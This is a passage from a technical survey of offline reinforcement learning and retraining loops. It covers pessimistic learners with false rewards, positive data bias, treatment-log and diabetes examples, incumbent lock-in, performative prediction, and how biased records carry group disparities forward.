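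| Recorded run | Steps on record | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the key and stays | 20 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wanders until time runs out | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Touches the lava at step 3 | 3 | −18 | −17 | −16 |

The key scores highest in every column, because the missing records lower a score by far more than any available reward raises it. If the false reward subtracted more than 10 points for touching the key, the learner would wander instead.

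It also depends on the good runs having the longest records. Li and colleagues call this kind of luck a *positive data bias*. To measure it, they consider a class of possible rewards and the policies that maximize each one without leaving the data. Let ε be the largest gap in true reward between the best policy and any of these policies. The bias is 1/ε. In the treatment log, a false reward could favor C, which is 0.5 worse than B, so the bias is 2. If the clinic had only ever given B, every reward would lead to B and the bias would be infinite.

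Li and colleagues' main theorem is that if the data cover the best policy and have a strong positive bias, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data comes close to the best policy and rarely leaves the data, whichever reward in the class it trains on. They describe offline reinforcement learning as doubly robust, because either a correct reward or a positive data bias is enough.

Data can have a positive bias even if no expert produced them. The hopper's random dataset came from a random policy, but it has a positive bias because the recordings end when the robot falls, so the longer ones tend to be better. Data from an expert who occasionally does something terrible are fine to imitate but have no positive bias, because a false reward can single out the terrible action.

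The hidden constraint can also improve safety. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 simulated navigation datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven when the best specialized algorithm was chosen for each task. On the four tasks that involved circling, however, ATAC reached roughly three to six times the limit.

### When the wrong reward does harm

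The halfcheetah cannot fall, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps, however good the run. On its medium data, ATAC with a false reward did about as well as imitation. On the medium-expert data, where only the reward distinguished good runs from mediocre ones, it scored between 41.0 and 46.4, far below the 64.4 of the policies that produced the data.

A robot can also survive without doing its task well. On the hopper's medium-replay data, PSPI kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps with the true, zero and reversed rewards, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward, 32.4 with zero and 31.0 with the reversed one. The hopper gets a point for each step it stays up, plus more for speed, so a score of about 31 is roughly what it would get for standing still. The data came from many policies and contained many ways to stay upright, most of them useless for moving forward.

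CQL's results on the walker look like the worst failure, but the cause is less clear. The table includes a control in which the team kept the true reward and deleted only the falls.

| Walker dataset | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
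| Expert | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

On the first three datasets, CQL collapsed even with the correct reward once the falls were removed from the data, so the false rewards may have done little extra damage. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without recorded endings. The expert almost never fell, so there was little to delete from its data, and CQL did well with any reward.

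The team made the deletion because a recorded fall counts as a permanent end state, so a learner could stay within the data forever by falling over. For 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, they instead marked success as a permanent end state and let failures time out after 500 steps. ATAC then inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed one, compared with 58% for imitation. But ATAC's success at inserting an object by hand fell from 80% to 36% with zero reward, and CQL opened a door in 82% of trials with the true reward but never with the reversed one. The positive bias in the data came from how the team marked the end of a run. In the original Meta-World environment, every run lasts 500 steps, and the team notes that data from that environment generally have no such bias.

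Such a decision can just as easily work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that when the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward would not lead to the right behavior. For example, a clinic's records might stop when a patient recovers and goes home. The reward is correctly set at 1 point for a recovery, but the learner plans over ten visits and counts each visit without a record as −1. A patient who recovers at the second visit scores 1 − 8 = −7, while one who stays ill for all ten visits scores 0. The learner will therefore choose the treatment that keeps patients ill. Raising the reward for recovery to 5 would not help, since the score would be −3, still below 0. Recording discharge as a lasting state with no further penalty would raise the score from −7 to 1.

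This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy from start to finish, and the clinic's records of its best outcomes stop partway. Li and colleagues add that changing the rewards cannot easily correct social biases in a dataset either, and they advise more care in deciding what data to collect.

### Narrow data and wide data

A clinic that had only ever given A would keep giving it regardless of the reward, and 60% of its patients would recover. If it had thousands of records on each of the three treatments, a correct reward could do more good and a wrong one more harm. A correct reward would lead the clinic to choose B and raise the recovery rate to 80%, while a reversed reward would lead it to choose C and lower the rate to 30%.

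ATAC shows the same pattern on the hopper. When the data came from one half-trained policy, it scored 84.8 with the true reward and at least 91.5 with the false rewards. With the more varied medium-replay data, it scored 101.5 with the true reward but as low as 48.1 with a false one. On the walker, the more varied data did not improve the score with the true reward (85.7, compared with 86.8), and the worst score with a false reward fell from 72.7 to 42.3. The datasets differ in quality as well as variety, so the comparison is only approximate.

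Researchers usually want offline data to be as exploratory as possible, but Li and colleagues argue that varied data can hurt when no good reward is available. Narrow data protect against a bad reward only by leaving few alternatives to what the incumbent system did, which also keeps a good reward from producing better behavior. Developers should therefore prefer narrow data if they trust the incumbent more than the reward, and varied data otherwise.

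This also complicates the interpretation of benchmarks. An algorithm can score well on the hopper's medium data without using the reward at all, so a high score there is poor evidence that it can find better actions. Li and colleagues propose training on false rewards as a control and estimating the data bias as

best possible return ÷ (best possible return − worst return under a false reward).

This calculation gives about 12 for the hopper's medium data, 1.9 for its medium-replay data and 1.7 for the halfcheetah's medium-expert data, using ATAC's scores in the first table and 100 as the best possible score.

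*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a control of this kind to test rewards learned from people's preferences. It trains IQL on each dataset twice, once with the true reward and once with every reward set to zero. The two scores serve as rough upper and lower limits for the score with a learned reward. If they are close, the dataset cannot be used to judge the learned reward. The paper notes that with expert data alone, the reward has little effect on offline algorithms, which behave much like imitation learning.

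The same effect may appear in diabetes care. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained a controller called PAINT on simulated patients' preferences and reversed some of the labels to mimic mistakes. Performance deteriorated significantly only when every label was wrong. When more than half the labels are reversed, they are wrong on average, so averaging out the errors cannot explain robustness beyond that point. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause but does not isolate its effect. PAINT was also less robust to complete reversal than ATAC was on the hopper's medium data, where a completely reversed reward did no harm.

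### Common prescriptions that may be poor ones

In medicine the most common decision is often to change nothing. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 1,302,461 visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the doctor had 13 options, such as keeping the current drugs, changing their doses or adding a new one. Doctors chose the most common option at 64% of visits and the rarest at 0.01%. They changed nothing at 51.2% of the visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect clinical inertia, in which busy or less experienced doctors fail to step up treatment, though the records do not show which decisions were mistakes.

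The reward gave 1 point for reaching the target, subtracted 2 for severe low blood sugar and subtracted 4 for complications or death. The team trained CQL with several penalty strengths α and compared it with DDQN, a standard learner without conservative training. In the table, "intensifies" is the share of visits above target at which the policy raises a dose or adds a drug. The last column shows how often the policy follows the rule against starting sulfonylureas, a class of diabetes drugs, in patients over 70.

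| Policy | Matches the doctors | Intensifies | Estimated value | Follows the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 | 98.1% |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 | 98.7% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 | 98.4% |
| CQL, resampled data | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 | 93.1% |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 | 93.1% |

With the strongest penalty, CQL intensified treatment slightly less often than the doctors did, even though the reward favored reaching the target. It had learned the doctors' inertia along with their caution. Simply removing the penalty is not a good solution, because DDQN, which has no such penalty, almost never agreed with the doctors and had a much lower estimated value than CQL.

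To address this, the team changes how often each treatment appears in the training data. They draw records with replacement, taking fewer from common treatments and repeating those from rare ones. The version in the table makes all 13 options equally frequent. CQL's penalty depends on each action's share of the log, so resampling makes CQL more cautious about common treatments and less cautious about rare ones. It doesn't change the distribution of outcomes that follow a given treatment in a given state.

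Resampling adds no evidence, however. If the small clinic resampled its 1,005 records this way, each treatment would have 335. The CQL penalty for always giving B would drop from 250α to 2α, but the penalty for always giving C would also be 2α, and C's single recovery would appear 335 times. With equal penalties, the learner would choose the treatment with the highest observed rate, which is C. The rarest option in the diabetes registry has about 130 visits, so there is more evidence about it than about C, but repeating each record hundreds of times adds no information about patients unlike those 130.

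Lowering α to 0.1 gave an estimated value of 5.5, compared with 5.7 for resampling. The difference is small, since the values with α = 0.1 varied by about 1.0 between runs. The milder penalty also kept more of the protection, whereas resampling reduced compliance with the age rule to 93.1%, the same as DDQN's. Using a filter to block the forbidden drugs afterward lowered the resampled policy's estimated value to 4.7. In a second experiment, on 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis, the estimated value rose from 0.175 to 0.210 with resampling and to 0.203 with the milder penalty. These gains are also small relative to the variation between runs.

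These values are all estimated from past records. The team gave more weight to patients whose doctors happened to make the choices that the new policy recommends. A policy that departs further from the doctors' choices has fewer such patients, so the records are less informative about it. If agreement at one visit were independent of agreement at the next, a policy that agreed with the doctors at 62.5% of visits would match them at five visits in a row about 10% of the time, and one that agreed at 41.3% would do so only about 1% of the time.

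### Choosing among a million actions

A video service or online shop may have to choose among millions of items, most of which rarely appear in any log. Developers often estimate the value of a new policy by weighting each recorded reward by π(a)/b(a), the new policy's probability of the action divided by the behavior policy's. Very rare actions get enormous weights, which make the estimate unstable. To reduce this instability, developers commonly clip the weights by replacing b(a) with a threshold τ whenever b(a) is smaller than τ.

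Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, shows what clipping does even with unlimited data. The best policy under the clipped estimate chooses the action with the highest

true value × b(a) ÷ max(b(a), τ).

With τ at 1%, A scores 0.60 in the treatment log, B 0.32 and C 0.03. The learner picks A, and can pick B only if τ is below about 0.53%. Clipping favors the incumbent's usual actions much as a penalty for uncertainty does, and more data do not correct this bias if τ stays fixed.

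Large action spaces also make the weighted estimates hard to maximize. Aouali proves that training can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and that the number of inferior solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, had already argued that this difficulty matters more than the accuracy of the estimates. They recommend a simpler objective, a form of imitation that gives more weight to actions with higher rewards. For a common class of simple policies, it has no inferior solutions where training can get stuck. In Aouali's tests on recommendation datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and one million items, such objectives produced better policies than the weighted estimates and were less sensitive to training settings.

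The gain in reliability comes with continued dependence on the incumbent. Even with unlimited data, the simplest version gives each action a probability proportional to its value times b(a). For the clinic, that would raise B's share from 0.40% to 0.53%. A version that also corrects for how often the incumbent chose each action, with τ at 1%, would raise it to 34%. Aouali lists this dependence on the behavior policy as a limitation and notes that the weighted estimates have a similar one. Restricting the learner to actions that occur in the log also made training more stable. A developer may therefore keep a system close to its incumbent because that makes it easier to train, even when there is plenty of evidence that a different system would be better.

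Aouali also shows that pessimism is not the best choice by every standard. Jin and colleagues' optimality result concerns the worst case. If the learner starts with correct probabilities for the kinds of problems it will face, no rule does better on average than choosing the action with the highest expected value. Suppose B is equally likely to have a success rate of 80% or 40% before anyone tries it. After three successes in four patients, its expected rate is 69%, and the clinic should switch from A to B. If the chance of the higher rate had started at one in four, the expected rate would be 59%, and the clinic should keep A.

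## What happens when a system is retrained on its own decisions

Each learner described so far trained once, on a log that others had produced. In practice, developers deploy the new system, record the results of its decisions and train again. The new system then becomes the behavior policy for the next round, and any action it has stopped taking is missing from the new data.

### The lock-in argument

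Suppose the clinic adopts the lower-confidence-bound rule, which scores each treatment by its observed success rate minus 1/√n. It gives every new patient the treatment with the highest score, adds the results to the log and recalculates the scores. The argument that it will never discover B has four steps:

1. Treatments with few records get low scores.
2. The clinic does not give treatments with low scores.
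3. A treatment that the clinic does not give produces no new records.
4. Without new records, a treatment's score does not change.

If A keeps working for 60% of patients, the scores develop as follows:

| New patients | Records of A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.568 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.578 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.590 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
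| 99,000 | 100,000 | 0.597 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

A's score climbs toward 0.6, while B's stays at 0.25 forever. By the last row, the clinic has missed about 19,800 recoveries. The doctors who produced the original log would have done better. They gave B to four patients in 1,000, and at that rate B's score would overtake A's after about 5,000 more patients.

The highest-average rule did badly on the fixed log but works better here. It would start with C, whose only patient recovered, and usually drop it after one or two more patients. It would then switch to B, whose recorded success rate has an 85% chance of never falling below A's 60%.

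Removing the pessimism does not rule out lock-in, because the highest-average rule still depends on lucky early results. If only one of B's first four patients had recovered, it would have rejected B as firmly as the pessimistic rule. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that both kinds of rule can fail this way. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products and buy the one with the higher score. Each product starts with the same number of reviews, N. If N is large enough and the difference in quality is below about 1/√N, the chance that no later customer ever buys the better product is at least a constant divided by √N. This holds for customers who compare plain averages and for pessimists of any degree. The treatment log is a harder case than this model, since A starts with 1,000 records and B with four.

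A few customers who instead score products by an upper bound can prevent most of the loss, if they are optimistic enough. Without them, people give up on the good option before they realize it is good, according to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026).

### Where the loop can break

The second step fails if choices are partly random. Suppose doctors occasionally overrule the clinic's system, so one patient in 100 gets B. B needs about 20 more patients to overtake A, so the system would switch after about 2,000 patients in total. This is *passive exploration*, in which a system learns only from what its current policy happens to sample, and no cases are chosen for the sake of learning.

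The fourth step fails if results for one treatment carry information about another. If B is a stronger dose of A, and pharmacologists know that it works exactly 20 percentage points more often, the clinic can also work out B's success rate from its records of A. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identified when such knowledge is enough for the highest-average rule to succeed. The obstacle is what they call a *decoy*, a possible world in which the inferior option has the same value as in reality but is the best available. For the clinic, a decoy is a world where A works 60% of the time and B 40%. No number of records of A can distinguish it from the real world, where B works 80% of the time.

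If the clinic's background knowledge rules out every decoy, the rule eventually settles on the best option. If one decoy remains, and the clinic starts with a single record of each option, there is some chance that it will forever choose the option that is best under the decoy. That chance can be very small, but Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where an option's value depends linearly or smoothly on its features. The rule does better when cases differ from one another and a simple formula links them. Some patients may then get B because it suits them in particular, and their results improve the estimates for everyone else. If the only link is that similar patients have similar results, the rule again fails on almost all problems.

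Lock-in can end by accident when conditions change, but a gradual decline in the favored treatment may not be enough. If resistance reduces A's success rate to 10%, A's past successes keep its average high, and its score falls below B's only after about 1,970 more patients. If the rate falls to 30% instead, A's score settles near 0.3, which is still above B's, and the clinic never tries B. A shortage of A would end the lock-in much sooner, because the rule would fall back on B, and B would have the higher score after about 20 patients.

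### From a small chance to none

Developers of language models often train a model on its own answers, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, prove that this procedure reaches the best action from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The theorem covers a single decision with a fixed list of actions, each with a positive average reward. It holds for any fixed number of training steps between fresh batches of answers, as long as the steps are not too large, and it assumes unlimited samples in every batch.

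In the simplest case, the model fits each batch exactly, and an action's new share is its old share times its average reward, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. In the clinic, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, each round. The last column shows what can go wrong with a limited number of patients.

| B's starting share | Round in which B overtakes A, with unlimited patients | Chance that nobody recovers on B in a first round of 1,000 patients |
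|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | 4% |
| One in a million | 49 | 99.9% |
| Zero | Never | 100% |

A tiny share only delays B when the number of patients is unlimited, but with 1,000 patients it probably eliminates B. If nobody recovers on B in a round, a model that fits that round exactly gives B a share of zero from then on. With 100 patients in a round, the chance of no recoveries on B is 73% even at a starting share of 0.4%. A policy that starts with full support can therefore lose it through sampling alone. Wang and colleagues leave finite samples to future work.

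The delay can also be much longer than the table suggests, because developers take gradient steps instead of fitting each batch exactly. Let x be the best action's starting probability and K the number of actions, at least three. If the model draws new samples after every step, the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as (1/x)^(K − 1). With three actions, a starting probability one-tenth as large makes this minimum 100 times as large. This happens because each step goes in the direction that raises reward fastest, which moves probability to a common, fairly good action and takes it from the rare best one. Taking about 1/x steps on each batch avoids this problem and needs only about (1/x) × ln(1/x) steps in total, ignoring constants.

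Wang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 and 100 actions, where the best action gave a reward of 1, the next 0.7 and the rest 0.3. When training used new samples after every step, the average reward stalled near 0.7 for a long time. With 512 steps per batch, it came close to 1. If a developer stopped training during the stall, the result would look exactly like lock-in.

Pessimistic retraining can also succeed if the good actions stay in use. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, study a learner that retrains on all its past data after each deployment and minimizes a pessimistic estimate of its losses. They prove that it converges to the best policy if every policy it could deploy gives the best action at least some fixed probability. Their bound contains a term that can be as large as one divided by that probability,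 or 250 for an action taken 0.4% of the time. The clinic fails this condition at the first update, when B's probability drops to zero. They call it "an interesting open question" whether a pessimistic learner could manage with less coverage.

Haddouche and Sakhi also tested the learner on image recognition, recast as a decision problem. The learner picks a label and sees the reward for that label only. It gets a reward 80% of the time when the label is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Training on its own decisions helped this learner because it started by choosing labels uniformly at random, and so tried every label. With the total number of choices held fixed, dividing them among 100 deployments instead of one raised the average reward from 0.21 to 0.56 on images with 100 possible labels, and from 0.68 to 0.79 on handwritten digits.

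### When predictions change the outcomes

In the clinic, decisions determine which outcomes appear in the log but not how well the treatments work. Many systems also affect the outcomes themselves. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and describe them with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that deploying it would produce. In *repeated risk minimization*, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, deploys the model that best fits those data, and repeats the process. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.

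Retraining converges when the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The loss must also be curved, so that a worse fit costs noticeably more, and smooth, so that its slope doesn't change abruptly. The condition is

ε × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1.

When two different models are each retrained on the data they produce, each round multiplies the difference between them by at most this factor. If the factor is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original difference remains after ten rounds. When the condition holds, all starting models converge to the same stable point, so the incumbent has no lasting effect. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a jam is predicted, so that a jam always forms when its forecast probability is below one-half and never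 forms otherwise. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model fits the world it has created, but another model might create a world that is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature x is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. The developer chooses θ to minimize the squared error. The stable and optimal choices are

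θ(stable) = μ/(1 − ε) and θ(optimal) = μ/(1 − 2ε).

If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25, with an average squared error of 0.1875. The optimal θ is 0.333, with an error of 0.1833. The optimal model's predictions slightly overstate the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and a bank that makes its customers' defaults more predictable does not necessarily help them.

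Under suitable conditions, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε, so the gap is small when feedback is weak. A unique stable point that is not optimal is also a different problem from lock-in, because retraining would reach that point whichever model was deployed first.

### Policies that change their own environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework to policies that affect both rewards and the states that follow. Its simplest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always taking b is stable and yields 0.5. With ε at 0.2, taking action a 25% of the time changes the rewards to 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, for an average of 0.525. But a learner retrained on those data drops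 a based only on b's higher reward, and b's reward then falls back to 0.5.

To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on how often the policy uses each state-action pair. The penalty must be strong relative to the environment's sensitivity. In their grid-world simulations, where a second agent reacted to the learner, retraining converged only when the penalty was large enough, and larger penalties made it converge faster.

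The finite-sample proof also requires that the deployed policy sufficiently covers the best policy for the environment it has created. At each update, the learner faces an offline problem in which its own latest policy is the behavior policy, so the coverage requirement from the treatment log applies again.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removes the sensitivity condition by having the learner draw each episode's policy at random from a mixture. Retraining can then always approach *local* stability, where no change of actions would improve the result when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it. *Global* stability requires that no other policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture creates. Mandal constructs an example with perfect local stability in which every mixture fails the global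 test by a fixed margin. The local test can miss an improvement that depends on acting differently in states the current policies rarely reach, because it gives those states almost no weight.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier retraining methods all aimed at stable policies, and proposes a method for finding the optimal one. This is hard because the learner has to account for how the environment would respond to a policy it has not yet deployed.

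### Retraining toward a stable signal

Some researchers worry that feedback loops will amplify whatever a model already does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining tends to do the opposite, provided that outcomes depend at least partly on something other than the model. Hardt's example is a video service that predicts watch time. Let f*(x) be the quality of video x, and h(x) the watch time that the deployed model predicts for it. Because the service promotes videos with high predictions, the average watch time is

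αf*(x) + βh(x),

where α is the strength of the stable signal and β the strength of the feedback. The developer refits the model in each round, with a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. The new model is

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) ÷ (1 + δ).

If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the model converges to

αf* ÷ (1 + δ − β).

This limit does not depend on the initial model. If watch time is 10% quality and 90% promotion, and there is no penalty, the initial model's influence shrinks by 10% per round and the predictions approach f*. If β is 1 or more, retraining without a penalty does not converge, but a large enough penalty δ makes it converge. The penalty reduces all predictions by the same factor, so the videos are still ranked by quality.

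The ranking can change if promotion helps some videos more than others. Hardt shows that each video's prediction then converges to its own signal divided by 1 + δ − β(x). For example, without a penalty (δ = 0), a video with a signal of 0.5 and a β of 0.5 ends at 1, while a better video with a signal of 0.6 and a β of 0.2 ends at 0.75. The initial model still doesn't affect the result, but retraining permanently ranks the worse video higher because it gains more from promotion.

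The reply to fears of lock-in also depends on the assumption in Hardt's model that deployment may change how often each kind of case appears in the data but may not remove any kind entirely. This excludes the third step of the lock-in argument, in which an abandoned action produces no data. For example, a video that the service never shows has no watch time, and a loan that a bank refuses has no repayment record. The model therefore shows that feedback alone does not preserve the incumbent's predictions, but it doesn't cover an incumbent that no longer takes some actions and so gets no data on them.

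Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own output. A model trained only on its own output doesn't change, because it already fits that output as well as possible. If 10% of each round's data is fresh real text, the difference between the model's distribution and the real one shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all old data in a growing pool and add new data in the same proportions, the difference shrinks only as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so the total number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold each time the difference halves. Keeping old data makes estimates more precise, but the model continues to train on its old behavior.

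These formulas assume unlimited data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that with finite data, an estimation error in one round changes the data for the next, so uncertainty carries over from round to round.

### Fixed and moving anchors

Hardt's penalty pulls predictions toward zero. Conservative update rules usually pull them toward an existing model, and the choice of that model matters a great deal. The two results below are not in Hardt's paper. They are new derivations that use the paper's model and change only the penalty.

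Suppose the penalty is δ times the squared distance from a fixed old model f0. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t) + δf0) ÷ (1 + δ),

and the model converges to

(αf* + δf0) ÷ (1 + δ − β).

The old model's influence now persists however many times the developer retrains. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and δ = 1, the limit is 0.29f* + 0.59f0, so the old model, f0, has about twice the weight of the signal, f*.

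Now suppose the penalty is on the distance from the latest model f(t), so that the anchor moves with each update. The rule becomes

f(t+1) = (αf* + (β + δ)f(t)) ÷ (1 + δ),

and the limit, if there is one, is αf* ÷ (1 − β). That is the same limit as with no penalty. When β lies between 0 and 1, the penalty only slows convergence. In the example, 65% of the remaining error survives each round, compared with 30% without a penalty.

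Two videos show the difference. The old model predicted 0 for the good video, which has a quality of 1, and 1 for the poor video, which has a quality of 0. Each cell gives the prediction for the good video, then the poor one.

| Penalty | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.03 | 0.71, 0 |
| Toward zero | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.003 | 0.29, 0 |
| Toward the fixed old model | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.29, 0.59 | 0.29, 0.59 |
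| Toward the latest model | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.27 | 0.71, 0 |

After one round, the two anchored models are identical, so that update alone does not show which of them will keep the old ranking. The model with the moving anchor ranks the good video first by the third round, but the model with the fixed anchor never does. In general, a fixed anchor preserves a wrong ranking of two videos if δ times the old model's error in comparing them exceeds α times their true difference in quality. More feedback does not change this, because β scales both predictions by the same factor.

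A moving anchor cannot make retraining converge if β is 1 or more, whereas a penalty toward zero or toward a fixed model can if δ is large enough. If β is negative, as with traffic forecasts that lead drivers to take another route, a moving anchor can make retraining more stable. At β = −2, retraining without a penalty swings ever more widely, but a moving anchor with δ = 1 halves the error each round.

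The same contrast appears in the treatment log under a KL penalty with λ = 1. If the reference is always the original doctors' policy, a learner that knows the true success rates gives B to 0.5% of patients in every round. If the reference is instead the previous round's policy, the ratio of B to A grows by 22% per round, and B overtakes A in the 28th. But in the first round, only about five patients in 1,000 would receive B. A learner that had to estimate B's success rate from so few patients could start choosing B less often before the 28th round.

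## How an incumbent's bias against a group survives

An incumbent that treats two groups differently also leaves different records of them. A system trained on those records can keep treating the groups differently even if none of its rules mentions a group. The records can be faulty in three ways, and pessimism has a different effect in each case.

| Fault in the records | Example | Effect of pessimism |
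|---|---|---|
| The incumbent rarely took an action for the group | Doctors seldom gave a treatment to patients from one neighborhood | Worsens the bias, because the group has to show a larger benefit |
| The recorded outcomes are skewed | Biased grading lowers one group's marks | Leaves the error as it is |
| Outcomes are missing for people the incumbent refused | A bank has no repayment records for rejected applicants | Keeps the refusals in place, though they can persist without pessimism too |

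Pessimism does reduce one danger, which is that a few lucky results will expose a group to a harmful treatment.

### Equal caution with unequal records

Suppose a new treatment raises the recovery rate from 60% to 70% in both the east and west of a city. Doctors have tried it on 400 patients from the east and 16 from the west, and the records show the true gain in both. The clinic knows the 60% rate precisely, so only the new treatment carries a penalty of 1/√n.

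| Patients | Records | Observed gain | Penalty | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Adopt |
| West | 16 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | Refuse |

The formula is the same for everyone, but it requires a gain of more than 0.25 for the west and only 0.05 for the east. The west would need more than 100 records for a gain of 0.1 to be enough. If the clinic retrains, the east's penalty shrinks with every new patient while the west's stays at 0.25.

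Other conservative rules can produce the same split. If each area had 4,000 patients, the new treatment would make up 10% of the records in the east and 0.4% in the west, so a 1% support threshold would forbid it only in the west. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the learner favors the new treatment over the old one in the east when λ is below about 0.046, but in the west only when λ is below about 0.018. Between those values, even a learner that knew the gains exactly would favor the new treatment only in the east.

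The argument for caution is that 16 patients are very few. The next table shows how likely each rule is to adopt the new treatment if the treatment really raises the recovery rate to 70%, and if it lowers the rate to 50%.

| Records | Rule | Adopts a helpful treatment | Adopts a harmful treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Highest average | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 400 | Pessimistic | 98% | Under 0.1% |
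| 16 | Highest average | 82% | 23% |
| 16 | Pessimistic | 10% | 0.2% |

The choice of rule hardly matters in the east. In the west, the pessimistic rule nearly eliminates the risk of harm but withholds a helpful treatment nine times out of ten. Neither rule gives patients in the west the care that patients in the east get, because the west has too few records.

If the clinic pooled the two areas, it would have 416 records, the penalty would fall to 0.049, and everyone would get the treatment. But pooling assumes that the treatment works equally well in both places. If it lowered the recovery rate in the west by 0.1, the pooled gain would still be 0.092, above the penalty, and the clinic would give the treatment to patients in the west even though it harms them.

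### Skewed outcomes

More records don't help if they are wrong. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of university admissions. The university wants to admit students by their potential but can only measure grades. If discrimination lowers the grades of equally able students of one gender, the records have *label bias*. If the university sees grades only for the students it admitted, they also have *selection bias*.

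Suppose 70% of the students in each of two groups have the ability to succeed, but biased grading records success rates of 70% for one group and 60% for the other. With 400 students in each group, a pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty of 0.05 for uncertainty and scores the groups 0.65 and 0.55. With 10,000 in each, the penalty falls to 0.01 and the scores are 0.69 and 0.59. More data makes the learner more confident in the false ten-point difference without reducing it. If the second group had only 100 records and the first had 400, the second group's larger penalty would widen the gap to 15 points.

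No one can tell from the records alone that the gap between groups is false. Rateike and colleagues assume that potential is distributed equally across groups, but acknowledge that this may not hold for every outcome a developer might choose. Someone has to judge whether it holds using knowledge from outside the records.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reviews evidence that criminal justice data also has this problem, because the chance of police learning about a crime varies significantly with race, sex and age. A model that treats arrests as a measure of crime partly learns whom the police catch, and the review cites studies in which this made racial bias worse.

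### Loans and bail

Data have *selective labels* when the outcome is visible only for cases that were decided one way. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Similarly, a judge learns whether a defendant will return to court without committing another offense only if the judge releases the defendant before trial.

A bank's records show which borrowers defaulted, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the incumbent rejected a whole group, the records give later models no evidence that this was wrong. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) notes an earlier result that a fixed cutoff for acceptance may make all later policies worse than necessary.

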